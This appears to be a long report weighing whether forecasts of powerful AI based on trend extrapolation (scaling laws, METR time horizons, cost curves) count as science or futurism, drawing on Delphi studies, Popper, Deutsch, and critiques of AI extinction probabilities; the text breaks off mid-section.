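# Is forecasting powerful AI from trends and intuition science or futurism?

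## What is being forecast, and by what methods

People who forecast powerful AI try to predict when machines will be able to do most of the intellectual work of skilled humans, including AI research. Computer scientists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and economists, professional forecasters and AI companies now do so too. They usually produce a timelines forecast, which is a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach some defined level. Some researchers treat this work as ordinary empirical forecasting, while critics see it as speculation with numbers attached. Others think governments should stop waiting for a reliable forecast and plan without one.

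Someone might believe a forecaster who gives powerful AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 for quite different reasons. She may have a graph of steadily climbing test scores, she may have estimated when computers will match the brain, or she may simply have been right about a lot of other things. Whether any of these is a good reason depends on exactly what she claims.

### Three kinds of claim

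Some forecasts are about results that anyone can measure within a year, such as whether an AI system will score above 80 per cent on a given benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) by next December. Such a forecast goes only a little beyond past scores.

The date of powerful AI is harder to forecast. The forecaster has to extend a trend much further and show that the quantity on her graph is related to intellectual work in general. People also have to agree beforehand on what would count as powerful AI arriving.

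The probability of a catastrophe, such as powerful AI killing most of humanity, is even harder to forecast. It depends on when the technology arrives, how companies build it and what governments do about it, and there are no earlier cases to count. If no catastrophe happens, someone who put the chance at 10 per cent and someone who put it at 1 per cent can both claim to have been right.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains all of these. Gordon and Helmer, who worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, asked panels of experts about the next fifty years. The space panel agreed closely about events in the next fifteen years, no doubt because its members knew the official timetable. The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and the sketch of the year 2000 that Gordon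 and Helmer drew from the answers includes "high-IQ machines". The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 per cent. All three results came from the same procedure, but the space experts could use launch schedules, while the automation experts had nothing similar. No third world war had occurred by 1974, but that neither confirmed nor refuted the 10 per cent estimate. Forecasting the launches correctly would have been no reason to trust the method on war.

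### Three methods

Extrapolation means continuing a measured trend beyond the data. For example, if the longest programming task AI systems can usually finish takes a skilled human one hour, and this length has doubled every six months, then four more doublings over the next two years would bring it to sixteen hours. A forecaster has to defend the assumption that the doubling will continue. To forecast powerful AI from this trend, they also have to defend the assumption that sixteen-hour programming tasks are a good guide to the rest of intellectual work.

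Where no trend exists, forecasters often argue by analogy. In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser (2016) found, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and that a little more money would buy "the baby Newton". His analogy rests on a single comparison, between machines and animal brains, whereas a reference class is a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency or a typical value. To take an invented example, if five of twenty large engineering projects met their announced dates, the forecaster would start with a 25 per cent chance that the next one will. Choosing a different twenty projects could change that starting estimate.

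A judgemental estimate comes from a person's considered intuition rather than a fit to data. Good also made estimates of this kind. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989, provided that anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 his estimate was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years.

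Hardly any forecast of powerful AI uses one of these methods alone, and the mix depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Gordon and Helmer thought that standard trend projections usually give fairly reliable results for plans five to ten years ahead, though planners begin to need intuition even then. Beyond that, they thought forecasters would inevitably rely more on intuition. Trend and intuition can also disagree. Their population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, considerably fewer than a plain extension of past growth implied, with the acceptance of birth control as the largest unknown. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, a billion more than the panel expected.

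In a forecast about AI, it is harder to tell which part rests on data and which on judgment. A graph may support the first few years, and somebody's sense of what the graph measures may supply the rest, but the reader sees only a single probability.

### Scoring a probability

Intuitive forecasts can be checked if there are enough of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70 per cent of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent probability should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

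Suppose three people forecast the answers to ten questions about whether AI systems will reach certain benchmark scores by the end of the year, and seven turn out yes. Ann said 70 per cent to all ten. Her calibration is perfect, but her Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50 per cent every time, because she didn't distinguish likely results from unlikely ones. Ben said 90 per cent to the seven that happened and 10 per cent to the three that did not, and he scores 0.01. Carl said 95 per cent to all ten and scores about 0.27, worse than if he had said 50 per cent every time, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes severely.

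Brier scoring works in this example because there are ten questions and a deadline in December. The arrival of powerful AI is a single event. A forecaster can split her distribution into several questions (by 2030, by 2035, by 2040), but the answers are correlated, so one surprise would improve or worsen all her scores. The score is also close to useless for catastrophes. If the catastrophe never happens, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, a tiny difference, though the two forecasters would want very different policies. So anyone who cites a good Brier score in support of a date for powerful AI must argue that skill at short-term questions carries over to a long-term one.

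### From Simon to the compute-based forecasts

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made two forecasts, only one of which had a deadline. He said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. That forecast was wrong, since no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. He also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which sets no date by which the forecast could be judged wrong.

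Three years later Simon did set a time limit. He wrote in 1960 (many later writers give the date as 1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon also predicted in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs on rough ground, some unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services. That reading seems generous. Comparative advantage concerns which tasks it is economical to leave to people, and a machine may be able to do a job that is still cheaper to give to a person. Simon made no exceptions to what machines would be technically able to do by 1980. How such a forecast is judged depends heavily on the definition used, since machines may be able to do a job decades before they actually do it.

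While Simon was giving his own forecasts, the logician Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher were at RAND, trying to turn expert opinion into a method. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer and Rescher (1959) argued that explanation and prediction have the same structure in an exact science, so the laws that explain the last eclipse also give the date of the next. In the inexact sciences, which in the RAND edition (1960) include engineering and medicine as well as most social science, the two differ in structure. An experienced doctor may foresee the course of an illness that she cannot derive from any law. According to the article *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, Helmer held that a prediction needs no strict logical derivation. If so, the systematic use of expert judgement is a legitimate tool, and it is a mistake to hold forecasters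 to the standards of astronomy.

The tool they had in mind was the Delphi method, which Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* credits with replacing the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of lone futurists. (Helmer co-founded that institute in 1968.) The experts never meet, so that nobody wins by eloquence or rank. They answer a questionnaire, the organisers send back a summary of the answers with dissenters' reasons, and the experts answer again. For the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 replied at least once, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. The study had six panels and four rounds, about two months apart. For each possible breakthrough, members of the science panel assigned probabilities to future periods, and the organisers used these to find the year by which each expert thought it as likely as not to have happened.

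The panel's median date for the wide use of drugs to alter personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 over successive rounds, a shift of 67 years in a matter of months. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds and the panel's membership had changed somewhat, and they were unsure what had moved the median. The final answers were much closer together than the first ones, but this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

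In *Delphi Assessment*, also written for RAND, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and called the conventional technique "scientifically unvalidated". He found that organisers chose their "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, and that they presented raw opinion as systematic prediction without tying the questions to any independent check. Gordon and Helmer had already argued that governments plan decades ahead in any case and rely on somebody's intuition to do it, so they should collect that intuition carefully. Sackman answered that convenience and low cost don't matter if the results are untrustworthy. Both sides have a point, and much of the current argument about AI timelines repeats this exchange with newer methods.

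In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil combined many trends into a "Law of Accelerating Returns", supported mainly by the regular doubling of computing power. He forecast human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, the singularity, when machine intelligence would multiply intelligence a billionfold.

Compute-based forecasts of the 2020s made the step from computing power to AI more explicit. Forecasters estimate how much computation training powerful AI would take, often by comparison with the brain, and then extend the trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to find the year in which somebody could afford it. Many of them track effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute. A critic can change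 one input to such a model and see how far the date moves, which nobody could do with Good's guesses. But the estimate of how much computation powerful AI requires still depends on an analogy and the forecaster's judgement.

### What "futurism" means, and what "scientific" means

In its neutral sense, futurism is the study of possible futures, and its practitioners often insist that they do not make predictions. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures and "predicting" to mean naming a single one. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, another of the field's founders, used "futurible" for a future that one can plausibly imagine developing from the present. By this standard, a timelines forecast is bolder than classical futurism because it puts probabilities on dates.

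"Futurism" is also a term of criticism. Whatley and Agar (2025) describe "speculative futurism" as a profitable trade that exploits horizon bias, their term for the tendency to think that a technology must be close if one can picture it clearly. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?*, a polemical opinion piece, calls Kurzweil a spiritual leader and denies that he is a scientist. Used this way, the word means that the forecaster has presented a hope or a sales pitch as knowledge. This is a criticism of method, so judging it requires some idea of what a sound method would look like.

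Philosophers don't agree on what counts as science. The best-known criterion is Karl Popper's, that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, but it has many critics. This report therefore uses three working tests, each of which a forecast can pass to a greater or lesser degree.

Other people should be able to inspect a forecast's steps and repeat them. Gordon and Helmer opened their Delphi study to inspection by printing their questions and describing their rounds, but a second team with different experts might well have got different dates.

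People who rely on the claim should also be able to find out if it is wrong early enough to change course. A reader of Kurzweil in 2005 had to wait 24 years to check his date for human-level AI. A forecaster can shorten the wait by saying what her view implies for next year, provided that a miss would count against the later date.

A forecasting method should also have a track record on similar questions, including its misses. Whatley and Agar looked for one at the Future Today Institute, a consultancy that sells "strategic foresight" to companies. In its 2022 report, the firm said that synthetic biology would make ageing a treatable pathology, but it didn't say when. Whatley and Agar asked for earlier reports to see how accurate they had been, and a spokesperson told them that the firm no longer kept its old reports.

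## The case that extrapolating AI trends is science

Other forecasters of technology do publish their old data, and some have used it to check how well extrapolation works. They claim only that if a quantity has changed steadily for years, and the measurements are public and have error bars, the steadiness is evidence about next year even if nobody can explain it. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses from a repeating cycle of about eighteen years, many centuries before anyone had a theory of gravity.

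Technology trends are less regular than the Moon's motion, so anyone extending one needs to know how often such trends continue and how large the errors usually are.

### Forecasting the costs of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts against historical data, basing each forecast only on earlier years. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they used five successive yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year, up to twenty years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this from each successive year, producing 6,391 forecasts.

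Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. Because y is a logarithm, a constant drift means a constant percentage change. Suppose a technology's price falls by about 10 per cent every year, and then a shortage raises it by 20 per cent. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so a forecaster would expect 10 per cent annual falls from the higher price. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the old data would instead expect the price to return to that line.

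Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive each year, and T years of them add a variance of s²T. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past changes, which gives the estimate a variance of s²/m, and she repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast. After T years the mistake is T times as large, so its variance is T² times as large. Adding the two gives the simplest form of the result:

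variance of the forecast error = s²(T + T²/m)

With six past changes (m = 6), a forecast two years ahead has a variance of (2 + 4/6)s², or about 2.7s², and a forecast six years ahead has a variance of (6 + 36/6)s², or 12s². The typical error, the square root of the variance, roughly doubles from 1.6s to 3.5s. Half of the variance at six years comes from misjudging the drift, and beyond six years most of it does. The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few data points, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 when m is 6.

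The errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts. Good years tended to follow good years, so the yearly shocks were not independent. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the size of the errors well over almost the whole range of horizons. More than eleven years ahead, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

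Every technology has its own reasons for getting cheaper, but Farmer and Lafond found that they could capture the long-term trends without using any knowledge of chemistry, electronics or brewing, and "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". Using 33 years of solar panel prices, which had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, they estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They contrasted this with expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They still thought that forecasters should use both trends and expert opinion.

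Under Wright's law, cost falls as the total number of units ever made grows, because manufacturers learn by doing. A follow-up on similar data, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that this causal model forecast only slightly better than a plain trend over time, and that the two methods nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This supports extrapolating without an explanation, but only as long as whatever drives the trend keeps growing at its usual rate. If AI companies suddenly stopped increasing their spending on computation, a forecaster who had only plotted progress against time would have no reason to change her forecast.

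Farmer and Lafond's selection of 53 technologies may also make their method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They dropped 13 of the original 66 for not improving significantly, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over each technology's whole record, including the years they were going to forecast, so they might have excluded a technology that improved for a decade and then stalled. The study is good evidence that established trends tend to continue and that forecasters can estimate the size of their errors. It provides little evidence about which technologies will have a trend in the first place.

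### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

One trend in AI is more regular than most cost curves. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and measure its errors with a number called the loss. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, over several orders of magnitude. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss to 10^(−0.05), or about 89 per cent, of its original value, and a hundred times as much reduces it to about 79 per cent.

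Part of this work needed correcting about two years later. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla, a model that outperformed one four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably count this correction in their favour, because Kaplan's team had published exact numbers that another team could test and find partly wrong.

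Companies also use scaling laws to make predictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored almost nothing on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that is right, a forecaster could predict next year's loss precisely and still not know what next year's models will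 be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 per cent to 17 per cent to 59 per cent. A researcher who gave marks for each correct digit would see gradual progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

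This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Anyone forecasting when AI can do the accounts needs to forecast the all-or-nothing score. But if researchers can measure p in small models, they can sometimes predict the jump. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4, forecasting its success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It also reported a task on which larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

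Later work partly supports both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss do about equally well on many tests, so loss is related to ability. But on some tests, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that give partial credit.

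In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, extrapolated benchmark scores to models trained with ten times as much computation. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

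So forecasters can predict loss very well, average scores fairly well and particular abilities rather badly. These predictions are useful for judging broad progress, but they don't give a date for powerful AI, because nobody knows what loss powerful AI would have. Some forecasters fill this gap by comparing AI to the brain. Others measure abilities directly instead of loss.

### How METR measures a time horizon

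The best-known direct measurement comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests how much AI models can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and builds the trend in four steps.

METR first measures how long its tasks take people by timing skilled professionals. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of successful attempts. If nobody has tried the task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates its length. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from about 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR 2026).

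Then each AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Next, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the model would succeed at about 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon, which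 is h × (1/4)^(1/β), would be about 70 minutes.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against the release dates of the leading models and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. Leaving out the few public tasks would have cut the estimate from about 12 hours to about 7.

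The slope of the line is much more certain than any single point on it. One of the original paper's main authors points out, in a note for METR on the measure's limits, that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds. Horizons have since grown by several orders of magnitude, so an error of that size barely changes the slope. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time.

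Outsiders can check this, because METR links to the data and code from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps the trend up to date. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. ErnestScribbler also identifies a bias but could not test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the slope would also be wrong.

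Unlike the consultancy that threw away its old reports, METR has also corrected its own work, as scientists do. In March 2026 it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models by up to about 20 per cent.

### Does a time horizon behave like a cost?

Farmer and Lafond's results apply to AI only if AI data resemble their cost data. The time horizon is in one respect a better candidate than most AI measurements, because task length has no upper limit. A steady trend in test scores must eventually end, since scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

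But the horizon has been growing unusually fast. The fastest-improving of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's horizon has doubled about every seven months or faster. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the larger its random shocks tend to be. If METR's trend were as noisy as DNA sequencing's (s = 0.83) and we estimated it from six yearly changes, the simple formula would give a typical forecast error of a factor of about 4 after two years and about 18 after six.

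On an exponential trend, an error of a factor of 18 is only about four doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon roughly two and a half years earlier or later than forecast. This is why people who extrapolate trends can tolerate large errors in the level. The real uncertainty would be wider, because the calculation leaves out the clustering of good years and treats s as known.

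Other differences are harder to put into the formula. Farmer and Lafond could check their method on dozens of largely separate technologies, whereas AI trends all describe the same few families of models. They also had fairly accurate prices, while the twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may partly reflect luck in the choice of tasks. Unlike a real shock, that measurement error wouldn't carry over to the next model.

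The unit may not be constant either. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with television sets, which improved in quality as their price fell. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through most of that easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of the measured growth in those years may have required less improvement in ability than the same growth would at longer horizons.

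### From twelve hours to a working month

METR's headline extrapolation was to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of human working time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 more times to reach that. METR's data support several doubling times. METR estimated 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The trend since 2019 has a doubling time of six to seven months, for which I use 207 days below.

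| Data used | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date reached | Horizon in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | 167 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 | about 72 hours |
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 | about 37 hours |

The original paper's extrapolation gave a date of about 2030. The trend since 2019 now gives 2028 because its starting point has moved, though its slope has hardly changed. According to the METR author's note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, while doubling every seven months would have produced about 2.4-fold growth. A forecaster who trusts the old trend line would treat recent models as temporarily ahead of it and keep a later date. Under Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, the lead is permanent, so the forecaster should start from the latest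 model.

Errors in the starting point affect the forecast less than the choice of years used to measure the trend. If Claude Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 7 hours, the month-long horizon would arrive two months later at the fastest pace and five months later at the slowest. The choice of years shifts the date by fifteen months, and that gap would widen with a more distant target.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts got better as they used more past data, up to the sixteen years they could test properly, which favours forecasting from the whole record since 2019. But more data only helps if the underlying rate of change stays the same. AI companies began training models heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for answers that a computer can check) in about 2024, which could plausibly have changed the pace. However, a forecaster who looks for a change in a trend will often find one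 in random noise. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

More evidence for a real change has appeared since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI in their work. This evidence comes from one company and its own version of the index, but it doesn't depend on METR's collection of timed tasks. If AI is speeding up AI research, a constant drift is the wrong model, and the error formula no longer covers the main uncertainty. Forecasters who let the doubling time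 shrink as AI improves must then guess how fast it shrinks. The METR author notes that in the timelines model of AI Futures, the group that earlier wrote the AI 2027 scenario, this guess alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

The forecasts in the table differ enough that new measurements could distinguish between them by early 2027, if METR can measure horizons that long. No task in its January 2026 collection was longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the collection as nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some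 abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

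## The case that it is futurism presented as science

A critic can accept all of METR's measurements and still deny that anyone can predict from them when powerful AI will arrive. Karl Popper gave two general arguments for this kind of doubt in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was criticizing Marx, John Stuart Mill and others who believed they had found the direction of history and could say where it would lead, a belief he called historicism.

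### Popper on trends and laws

Popper first argues that a trend is not a law. A law holds everywhere, and scientists combine it with facts about a particular case to predict what will happen. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints an example from the book, in which a kind of thread breaks under any weight above one pound. If somebody hangs two pounds on such a thread, we can predict that it will break. A trend only describes what happened in one place over one period, and it continues only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx saw that factories and machines were accumulating, but Popper pointed out that nobody should expect this to continue if the population were shrinking fast.

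Most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Popper called the unconditional kind ("Y will happen") prophecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. The Babylonians, who predicted eclipses without a theory, had the same advantage. Human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper saw no reason to think that people who can predict eclipses can also predict revolutions.

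He accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but complained that historicists couldn't imagine their favourite trend ending. An AI forecaster can meet this complaint by listing the conditions under which she expects a trend to continue. She might say that the time horizon will reach a month by 2028 if companies keep increasing their spending on computation and chip factories can meet the demand.

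A government that wants to know when powerful AI will arrive also has to know whether the conditions attached to a forecast will hold. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if investment keeps growing and 10 per cent if it stalls, and thinks growth and stalling are equally likely. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 per cent. A measured trend might support the 60 per cent figure, but the even odds on investment come from her opinion of investors, wars and elections. Stating the forecast conditionally shows readers which part they can dispute, but it doesn't make that opinion more scientific.

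Popper also doubted that anyone could learn a law from a single history. He wrote that however carefully you watch one caterpillar, you won't learn that it will turn into a butterfly. Farmer and Lafond have a good answer to this for costs, because they studied 53 technologies. But their answer doesn't extend to the development of powerful AI, because nobody has seen another society go through it.

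### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

Popper's second argument starts from the growth of knowledge, which strongly influences history. Nobody can scientifically predict what we will come to know, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, notes that Popper admitted this outline was not a proof. He thought he had proved elsewhere that no person or machine can scientifically predict its own future results. He also accepted that social scientists could make conditional predictions, and he ruled out forecasts of history only so far as new knowledge affects it. That limit doesn't help AI forecasters much, because progress in AI consists largely of new knowledge.

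The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. By a good explanation he means one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. Talking to Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he admired an argument he remembered from Jules Verne, which inferred a southern continent from how icebergs form rather than from a trend in the discovery of continents. There are more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North, icebergs come from glaciers, and glaciers form on land, so there must be a continent in the south.

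Deutsch's example of prophecy is a forecast of energy production made in 1900, which could not have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power would probably have been wrong. She might have expected it to replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because she couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

In a passage that Zender quotes in *The Unknowable Future*, Deutsch denies that a good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new ideas will affect it. But he doesn't seem to apply this consistently. He praised a book for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, even though its forecast of a collapse in about 1984 was several years too early. New ideas surely affected that collapse too. If a good enough explanation can justify a rough date for the end of the Soviet Union, it might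 also justify one for powerful AI.

A better reply from people who extrapolate trends is that they can forecast a rate of improvement without knowing the inventions behind it. Nobody could have listed in advance all the changes that made solar panels cheaper, yet Farmer and Lafond could forecast costs like those of solar panels, and roughly how large their errors would be. An insurance company can similarly forecast how many of its customers will crash without knowing which ones. Popper showed at most that we cannot predict the content of a discovery, which leaves open whether we can predict how a steady flow of discoveries will change a price or a test score.

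This reply works when many small discoveries contribute to the same measured quantity, so that no single one matters much, but not if powerful AI requires one particular idea that nobody has had. Someone in 1900 with excellent records of the price of coal power could perhaps have forecast its future price, but not when the first nuclear reactor would open. Deutsch thinks AI is in a similar position. In Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that progress in AI is not progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that is a person, and that AGI showed no sign of being imminent.

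A forecaster could treat breakthroughs as random arrivals. If breakthroughs of the necessary size came once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. But she would have to decide which past ideas were big enough to count, and the next breakthrough might not be the one that powerful AI still needs.

Nobody knows whether powerful AI requires a new idea. METR found that AI is weaker at work that needs judgement, which could mean that such work requires a new idea or that the ability will come later on the same trend. A forecaster should give some weight to the first possibility, which makes late dates more likely than the trend alone suggests. But critics can't use it to show that powerful AI is far away, because if discoveries are unpredictable, someone could make the necessary one next year.

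### Narayanan and Kapoor on the probability of extinction

The most detailed recent case against these forecasts is narrower. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to academics making such estimates or companies using them. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail here.

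A forecaster could use induction, which means estimating a risk from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might change by about 20 per cent if the insurer chose a different set of drivers. Human extinction by AI has no such set of similar cases, or reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) or lose control of it.

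She could instead deduce the probability from a theory, as is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to impacts larger than any on record. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance. Some forecasters assume that powerful AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. The assumption also does not help predict whether people would lose control.

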